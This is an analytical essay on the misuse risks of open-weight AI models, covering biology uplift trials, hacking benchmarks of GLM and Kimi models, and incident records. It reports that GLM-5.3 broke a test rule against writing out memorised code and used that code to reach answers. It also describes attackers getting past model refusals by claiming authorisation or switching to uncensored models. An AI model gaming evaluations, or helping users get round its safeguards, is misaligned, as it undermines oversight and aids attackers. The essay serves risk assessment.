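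The nonprofit Active Site then ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks that together resemble the work of reconstructing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory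 board but no authority over the design.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, that interval means a success rate of anywhere from under 2% to about 17% with one. The data are compatible with models seriously hindering people and with models more than doubling their success rate.

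Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which their sample was large enough to tell apart. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that outside forecasters also overestimated the success rates, with median predictions of 12% and 27%. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

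The secondary results lean towards some benefit. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, which 68.8% of them completed compared with 55.3% of the others. They were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that having a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

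They concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion but brought a modest benefit. A later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models weakens many readers' interpretation that hands-on skill was the real barrier and that a better model would not help much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, looked at one task that began with choices a person could make at a computer. The original paper counted 56 people with models as having made one of those choices correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them had gone into the laboratory with an approach that could have worked. The rest had not, often because the models had given them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted.

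The 41% may overstate the participants' ability, since people who made the right choices at the computer may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. If bad advice contributed to participants' difficulties, repeating the trial with current models could show a larger effect.

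### Trials on screens and on paper

Models help much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 worked either only with models or only without them. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them.

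Zhang and colleagues describe novices as becoming 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, while the share of right answers rose about three and a half times. Even the bottom of the interval is a large effect, so this is good evidence that models help novices answer such questions.

The trial by Zhang and colleagues is weaker evidence that AI models help anyone build something. On one task, where both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, people with models scored no better than people without them (0.53 and 0.58). Zhang and colleagues suspect that models help most with finding the right source, and that handing over the paper removed that step. A determined attacker might find the paper without a model's help. On many of the tasks, the models scored higher alone than with a novice,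 so the participants were not getting the most out of them.

Developers run their own trials before releasing models. In 2025, Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as eight to ten people. A ratio from so few people is very uncertain, but weak evidence can justify adding safeguards to a closed model because that step is reversible.

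*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial by Amazon, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack using either the internet or an unreleased Amazon model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met these criteria.

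The study's design limits what its result can show. Gupta and colleagues report balancing the groups by participants' earlier experience with AI, but they do not mention assigning people at random. The people who revised their plans with the model did so on a second day, and no comparison group came back to revise without it, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra day. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports a Meta hacking trial with a similar weakness. All 62 participants were Meta employees who worked for an hour without Llama 3 and then for an hour with it, so any change could reflect practice, tiredness or the different challenges in the second hour.

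Amazon's strict definition also means that finding "no material uplift" in the other three fields does not rule out a smaller uplift. Each group had 35 to 49 people, and the non-scientific parts of the chemical plans did improve somewhat when people revised them with the model. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to set a demanding threshold, although Amazon's did not prevent an unwelcome result.

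Later studies can also misreport earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues write that OpenAI's 2024 evaluation relied on qualitative judgments without a control group or randomisation, but the evaluation had both. People who cite uplift trials in policy debates should check the original study's design.

### From a model's help to the effect of releasing it

Most of these trials tested closed models, and nearly all compared people who had a model with people who had none.

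| Trial | Model | Safeguards during the trial | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Llama 2, open-weight | Kept in one version, removed from the other | The two versions |
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models | On, with advice on getting round them | Internet only |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, closed | Refusals off for experts, on for students | Internet only |
| Hong and colleagues | Several closed models | Classifiers off | Internet only |
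| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly closed models | On | Internet only |
| Gupta and colleagues | Unreleased Amazon model | Tested before Amazon strengthened them | Internet only |

A trial of a closed model with its safeguards off is a reasonable guide to what people could do with an open-weight model of the same ability. But web search is the wrong baseline for deciding whether to release a model's weights, because even without the release, criminals could try to get past the closed model's safeguards or use an older open model.

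Two of the trials give some evidence of how well such safeguards work. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants who had access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. If criminals had as little trouble, releasing the weights would add little to what they could do. However, the participants were answering test questions, which a filter may classify as ordinary science, and none risked losing an account or attracting police attention.

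After its radiological trial, Amazon trained the model against the weaknesses it had found and updated the system that screens requests and answers. In a second round of tests, the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Neither measure would reliably stop someone with their own copy of the model, so the same trial could justify releasing it through a monitored service but count against publishing its weights.

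The participants also differ from real attackers in ways that bias the results in both directions. Active Site's volunteers received equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find. But they could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and two in five of those with models never showed a model a picture of their work. An attacker might be more patient or have a skilled partner. Trials of novices also don't show how much a model helps trained biologists, who start much closer to success. An essay published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls for work on expert trials to begin now, though it says that experts are harder to recruit and that success in new research is harder to define.

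A trial also measures how many participants succeed, but not how many people would try. Gopal and colleagues argue that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. If so, a model that makes the work look easier could raise the risk without improving anyone's chance of success, and no experiment with recruited volunteers would detect that increase.

These trials are also slow. According to METR, four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Kimi K3, released nearly a year after the trial ended, is probably more capable than any model the participants used. A government therefore cannot rely on the trial's result for reassurance about today's open weights. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. It limits this proposal to releases that developers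 can at least partly reverse, so the developer of an open-weight model would need the trial's result before publishing the weights.

### A trial aimed at openness

To isolate the effect of openness, a trial would give two groups the same model in different forms. One group would use it through a monitored service with refusals, filters and account bans. The other would have a private copy with the safeguards removed and any extra training and tools an attacker could plausibly add. Both groups would have access to the internet and existing open models. The first group would need to be allowed to disguise their aims and open new accounts, as criminals do. The difference in success between the groups would estimate how much openly releasing the model helps people who try to misuse it.

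Gopal and colleagues came closest to making this comparison, but each of their participants used both versions and told both that their intentions were malicious. The researchers chose this design to imitate a future model with perfect safeguards. The result shows what release would add if closed models never gave dangerous help, so it is an upper limit for that model, not an estimate of the actual effect.

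Researchers can practically assign people to different models at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make AI training software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. The task was harmless, but researchers could use the same design for dangerous tasks. They could also use it to measure benefits by comparing how well ordinary users do with the best open model and with the closed model they would otherwise buy.

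The number of participants a trial needs depends on the decision it is meant to inform. In the invented test with seven baselines, 40% of people succeeded with the new open model, 38% with the best open competitor and 17% with a safeguarded closed model. To learn what people gain from having any open model at all, a government would compare 40% with 17%, which would take about 57 people per group. To learn what one more release adds, it would compare 40% with 38%, which would take about 9,300 people per group. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, by METR's figures. Most of that was fixed cost, so a larger trial would not cost proportionally more, but nobody is likely to run an eight-week laboratory trial with 18,600 novices before each release. Human trials can therefore inform general policy on open weights, but decisions about single releases will have to rest mainly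 on tests of the models themselves.

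## Capability tests of open-weight models

In a capability test, testers give a model a set of tasks, score its work and compare its score with those of other models. This is much faster than running a human trial. British and American officials published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot AI launched it. Many of the 2026 tests of open-weight models concern hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked.

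### Turning scores into months

The capability gap is how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones on a given test. Testers measure it by running both kinds of model on the same tasks, finding the older closed model that the open one matches, and counting the months between the two releases.

In an invented example, closed models released in January, March and June solve 30%, 45% and 70% of the tasks. An open-weight model released in July solves 44%. It nearly matches the March model, so the gap is about four months.

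The number of months does not measure how much less capable the open model is. If the June model had solved 95% of the tasks, the gap would still be four months, although the open model would be much further behind in ability. The count also starts when the closed model is released, and its developer may have been using it privately before then. Finally, the gap describes past progress, and open developers may need more or less time to reach the next level than they needed for the last one.

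### The British estimate

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and frontier models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which AISI picked because each might have been the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

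The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years of experience, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

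The second part used simulated computer networks. In the network that AISI describes in detail, a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

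AISI's estimate of four to seven months is the range of results across different tests, not a margin of error. V4-Pro does not fit this range well, because on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro trailed the best by more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks.

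The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The change suggests open models are catching up, but the comparison covers so few models that one unusually strong release could shift it. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

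Open models were also cheaper to run, at their developers' advertised prices.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A 100-million-token run on a simulated network | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| A task that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| A task that both models always solve | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

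AISI names several limits, which bias the results in different directions. The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Each attack also began with the model already inside the network. These features make the tests easier than most real attacks. But AISI put little effort into elicitation (getting a model to perform at its best), so it probably underestimated the open models slightly. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task.

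Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on the same network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. This shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

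### Three assessments of GLM-5.2

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached a similar view of GLM-5.2 using different tasks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several tests into one score with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. On this scale, a model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GLM-5.2's hacking score was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall score was close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

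CAISI's individual results show how much a gap depends on the test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition problems | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Fixing faults in public software projects | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Building exploits for flaws in Chrome | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, with unpublished tests | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

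Every model scores near the maximum on the mathematics problems, and the gap disappears. The gap is widest on the last test, which CAISI wrote and has not published, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

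The Chrome test, called ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw and asks it to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A model earns partial credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3's score of 32% came entirely from partial credit. It did not reach the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, in any of the 41 cases. The best closed models reached that stage in an average of 20 cases.

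Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, also placed GLM-5.2 in the same range as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model did well on short tasks but completed none of the multi-stage attacks and made no complete discovery in open-ended research on real software. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the multi-stage attacks, argues that isolated tasks don't capture the uncertainty of a real campaign or how each step depends on earlier ones. AISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 trailed by more on the simulated network than on the narrow tasks.

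The nonprofit SaferAI was more alarmed. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. But Opus 4.7 refused so many requests that SaferAI could not finish testing its hacking ability, so the hacking test does not measure how far GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.7. CAISI avoided this problem by testing closed models with their filters switched off.

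### Is GLM-5.3 as good as Mythos?

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 with additional training, and that it more than doubles GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests. Zhipu calls the improvement emergent and faster than it expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, so the improvement was hardly accidental.

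Developers have an interest in reporting high scores, but governments have confirmed much of what GLM-5.3's developer reported. Japan's AI safety institute also found that the model's ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The House committees noted that CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 above every earlier open-weight model.

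Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview, which it had held back in April. In the tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%).

Chance alone could produce a difference that small. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

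**√[(0.122 × 0.878 + 0.137 × 0.863) ÷ 410] ≈ 0.023**

or 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.6 points, so the interval runs from about −3 to +6. GLM-5.3 might be slightly better than Mythos Preview at this task, or Mythos Preview might succeed up to 60% more often.

The attempts were not independent, however, because each model tried the same bugs repeatedly. Suppose the 410 attempts consisted of ten at each of 41 bugs. If a model nearly always succeeds on some bugs and nearly always fails on the rest, repeat attempts add almost no information. The effective sample is then about 41, and the interval widens to roughly −13 to +16 points. The six extra successes would amount to less than one extra bug. If the same bugs were easy for both models, comparing the models bug by bug would recover some of the lost precision. But a few dozen bugs would still be a small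 sample of the flaws an attacker might use.

The result does support the more modest claim that GLM-5.3 can do a kind of work that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release four months earlier. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its choice of test deserves scrutiny, but CAISI reached a similar conclusion in its own assessment, published twelve days before Anthropic's.

GLM-5.3 was less impressive on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Counting scenarios completed at least once can overstate how reliably a model succeeds if it gets many tries. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. An attacker may need only one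 success, but failed attempts on a real network could alert the victim.

The cheating in the headline happened in other tests, so it does not undermine the 3-of-13 result. In those tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, which let it compare the altered program with the original and spot the changes. The rules allowed this, but when Irregular explicitly banned the model from writing out remembered code, it repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

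A model will probably do worse at finding undiscovered flaws in real software than at finding planted ones in a test, because there is no clean version for it to have memorized. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so the problem may inflate scores for both open and closed models without changing the gap much.

Depending on the test, GLM-5.3 was eight months behind the best closed models, four months behind, or ahead of them. Irregular first saw similar progress on its scenarios in GPT-5.2, which is eight months older. On Anthropic's exploit test, GLM-5.3 scored close to a model four months older. In Zhipu's own results, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, and beat the newer closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Citing a single figure for the gap hides these differences, and advocates can choose whichever figure suits their argument.

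| Assessor | Interest | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government body with nothing to sell, in a government that wants American AI to lead | Hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model so far |
| Irregular | Security company that also tests closed models and gains when buyers worry about AI hacking | Similar range to Opus 4.6, but no multi-stage attack completed | 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks completed |
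| SaferAI | Nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety | A few months behind leading closed models | No assessment |
| Anthropic | Sells competing closed models | No assessment | Close to Mythos Preview at building exploits |

The assessors have different interests but agree on the main points. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind, GLM-5.3 was a large step forward, and both models were weaker at long attacks than at short tasks. They also agree that the safeguards do little to stop hacking.

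### Refusals and worst-case training

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their usual protections. SaferAI reported no refusals from GLM-5.2 on any hacking or biology task. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks, which looked like ordinary security work. Studies that use different wording can therefore report very different refusal rates for the same model.

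CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because people who download the model can remove its refusals. A refusal rate still indicates how often the model refuses requests from users who do not modify it, including those who use it through a hosting service.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what a skilled group could later train the model to do. OpenAI tried to find out in 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers acted as a well-funded attacker and trained one copy of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They trained the first on biology problems relevant to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and the second on hacking exercises.

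OpenAI then compared the trained copies with o3, a closed model that it had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields, and with other open-weight models. The copies did worse than o3. They were at most slightly better in biology than the other open-weight models and did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

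OpenAI's test suits a release decision better than the others because it examines what the model could become after release. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place and AISI did little to improve the open models it tested, so both measured roughly what a downloader gets on the first day. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it chose the danger level, the comparison models and the amount of training. An outside tester could repeat the test and make these choices independently. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also cites the study for its finding that filtering hazardous material out of the training data had not worked for gpt-oss.

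A worst-case test can also become outdated. About two months after GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its exploitation scores through extra training alone. Zhipu did that training, but GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough skill and computing power could have attempted something similar. If testers had trained GLM-5.2 for a week in June and seen little improvement, they would have underestimated what its weights made possible by August. Before a release, testers should therefore report how much training they tried and whether the scores were still rising when they stopped.

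### From a test score to harm

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes in favour of open models, argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that an attacker needs more than a model that builds exploits to cause harm. The attacker must also find targets that have the flaw, deliver the exploit, avoid detection, and turn access into money or damage. Lambert makes this argument about a demonstration he quotes from the research group Epoch AI's October work on open-weight models and the patch gap. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it with Firefox. An attacker would still have to put such a site online and get people with a vulnerable browser to visit it.

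The patch gap is the time between a fix for a flaw becoming public and users receiving it. Attackers can use the fix to find the flaw, so users are exposed until they update. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* puts the median gap at 19 days for the Firefox fixes it studied. Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into working exploits and built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. With a 19-day gap, most users will have the fix before an expert who needs three weeks can build an exploit, but a model that needs one day would leave them exposed for 18 days.

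A government can reduce that exposure without deciding anything about open weights. Cutting the patch gap from 19 days to 5 would protect users against every attacker, whichever model the attacker uses. Companies can also use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic says that the defenders it gave Mythos Preview to found more than 10,000 flaws, and Zhipu says that its models have found over 2,400. But each flaw needs a fix, and each public fix starts another patch gap, so users may be more exposed for a time if AI finds flaws faster than people can install the updates.

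Experts disagree about how much the remaining steps hold attackers back. Anthropic accepts that they take time and resources, but says scarce expertise historically limited building the exploit more than any other step. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, and that a privately run AI agent could help with many different tasks.

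Suppose an attack has five steps, with success rates of 20%, 40%, 30%, 50% and 50%, so that the whole attack succeeds 0.6% of the time. If a model doubles the success rate of exploit-building alone, the total rises to 1.2%. If it raises the rate of every step by half, the total rises to about 4.6%, nearly eight times the original. A test of exploit-building can reveal only the first kind of improvement. Irregular's scenarios and AISI's networks cover more of the steps, but both leave out finding a victim and profiting from the attack, and AISI's networks also leave out defenders. Adding defenders who respond to alarms would make the networks much more informative.

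Skill and money also limit who can use a model once its weights are public. Lambert argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April) that far more people can download a leading model than can run it. He guessed that a model the size of Mythos Preview might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, though he stressed that these were rough estimates. Its users would also need software that lets the model operate tools and keep track of its work. He concluded that such a model would strengthen the best attackers but would not give every teenager the ability to carry out attacks.

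The cost of running a capable open-weight model appears to be falling fast. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Lambert's guess for Mythos Preview. CAISI ran a compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights take up about 750 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight large chips. At the rate Lambert assumed, about $4 per chip per hour, that server would cost around $800 a day. Using a hosted model is cheaper still. Anthropic put the cost of building one reliable attack on Chrome with a smaller version of GLM-5.3 at $20.40, according to a machine-written summary on the French news site Le Fil IA (2026).

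That $20.40 assumes the prices of Zhipu's own service, where Zhipu could in principle monitor customers and ban them. An attacker who wants privacy has to rent or buy a server, which costs more because they pay for it even when it is idle. The extra cost will matter less if smaller models keep improving, because they run on cheaper machines. In AISI's tests, V4-Pro did the same tasks as a closed model five months older for about one forty-fifth of the price, although part of that difference may reflect the companies' profit margins.

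Lambert's argument was stronger in April than it is now. He had welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months before open developers match a closed model's capabilities, but GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits in about four months. In October he wrote that he largely stood by his view that an open-weight Mythos would not have been a catastrophe, but that he was nervous about it. He stood by it partly because he saw little public evidence of harm from GLM-5.3. Operating costs and a lack of skills limit how many people can misuse a model this year, but a government that imposes no restrictions for those reasons would need to check the costs again with every major release.

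## Incident records and the absence of recorded harm

Lambert's remaining confidence is based partly on there being little public evidence that GLM-5.3 has harmed anyone. But harm from an open-weight model often would not become public, so the shortage of evidence offers little reassurance.

### How misuse comes to light

The developer of a closed model can search its customers' prompts for signs of an attack and publish what it finds. When people run a private copy of an open-weight model, its developer has no record of their prompts, so investigators have to rely on evidence from the victim's or the attacker's machines. The victim's logs record the commands that arrived, but investigators can't tell from a command which model wrote it.

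Raw counts of known cases are misleading when investigators detect misuse of closed and open models at different rates. Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed models and 1,000 use private copies of open ones. If investigators identify 20% of those using closed models and 2% of those using open ones, the public record will contain 200 closed-model cases and 20 open-model cases. A reader would conclude that criminals misuse closed models ten times as often. Correcting the counts would require knowing both detection rates, which nobody has measured.

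Developers of closed models also miss a lot of misuse. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that he had permission, and continued. The security firm OALABS learned of this because someone gave it a copy of his working folder, which he had left on a hacked server. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. That is plausible, but the case involved only closed models.

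Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied the prompt logs that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor leave on a user's computer. Most of the attackers it found got past safeguards simply by claiming to own the target or to have permission. When a model refused one attacker, the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which carried out the request. Because Talos started from traces of cloud-based tools, its sample probably underrepresents attackers who use only private models, so this one case is weak evidence of how common switching is.

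Official statistics have a different weakness, which is that they may record how attackers got in but not whether they used AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote access services. Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them*, also reports the centre's finding that recent state-backed attacks mostly exploited known flaws and did not use advanced autonomous AI. That finding is some evidence that AI had not yet transformed these attacks. The 88% figure doesn't support the same conclusion, because attacks that use AI can fall into the same four categories. If an AI agent guesses an employee's password, for example, the incident still counts as misuse of a valid account.

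Joshua Saxe, who used to test models' hacking abilities at Meta, told ChinaTalk that no part of the US government tracks all the signs of how adversaries use AI. He wants to set up an organisation to estimate from indirect evidence how ransomware gangs use AI, since outsiders can't observe this directly. He also said that attackers mostly rely on deception and known bugs. He may be right, but the lack of direct observation also limits how confident anyone can be about that.

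### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an attack in which AI agents did much of the work. Dream had found the attackers' archive of about 1,400 files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the attackers' system ran up to eight agents at once over roughly four days in early July, broke into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that a campaign from overseas had combined conventional hacking with AI agents.

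The attackers used Hermes and OpenClaw, which are open-source agent frameworks. An agent framework is software that lets a language model operate tools and divide a task among several agents, and it works as easily with a closed model as with an open one. Some of the coverage confused the frameworks with models. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* opened by saying that the hackers had used open-source AI models. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* described the eight agents as "eight open-source AI models". The same article later quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who points out that Dream did not identify the model.

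The models at first refused some steps, and the attackers got past the refusals by presenting the operation as an authorised security test. This is slight evidence against a modified open-weight model, because anyone with a private copy could have removed the refusals beforehand. The attackers may have used a closed model, a hosted open one, or an unmodified download.

The case is therefore good evidence that AI agents helped to breach a government, but it provides almost no evidence about open weights. Hogue-Spears also notes that Dream, which sells cyber defence, published no technical traces that other investigators could look for. Dream claims in its summary that the attackers installed backdoors, but in its account of the attack it describes the system blocking one.

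The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* handles the uncertainty well. It draws on four published reports and lists Hermes, OpenClaw and "large language models" without naming a model. But a researcher who counted open-weight incidents by searching headlines and summaries would probably include it. Even when reports name a model, they may not show how the attacker accessed it. Public reports linked the autumn breaches at South Korean banks to a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek also offers its models through its own service, so the name alone does not show that the attacker had a private copy.

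### Sexual images

The record is much stronger for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, because the harmful image is itself evidence and people who make such images often share their tools publicly. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open image generators added considerably to this risk.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) analysed the descriptions of models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. They found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. The makers had fine-tuned open models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, often by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Training an add-on can take as few as 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on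 a powerful home computer.

Those figures measure the supply of tools, not the number of victims. The average variant had about 430 downloads, but one person may download a file repeatedly, and one copy can produce thousands of images. Many but not all descriptions indicated that the variant was for sexual images. The count also leaves out variants that people trained and kept private.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counts the images themselves. For a 2023 report, its analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. They examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 criminal under British law. The report described offenders running freely downloadable generators offline, where nobody could detect them. In 2025 the charity confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual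 abuse, up from 13 in 2024.

The forum count covers one forum for a month, while the video count covers everything analysts confirmed in a year from public reports and their own searches, so the two don't form a single series. More searching could explain part of the rise in videos, but a 260-fold increase is hard to explain without a large change in what offenders were making. Both counts miss material that nobody shared. Analysts usually can't tell from a video alone which model made it, so the evidence linking videos to open models depends partly on what offenders write about their methods.

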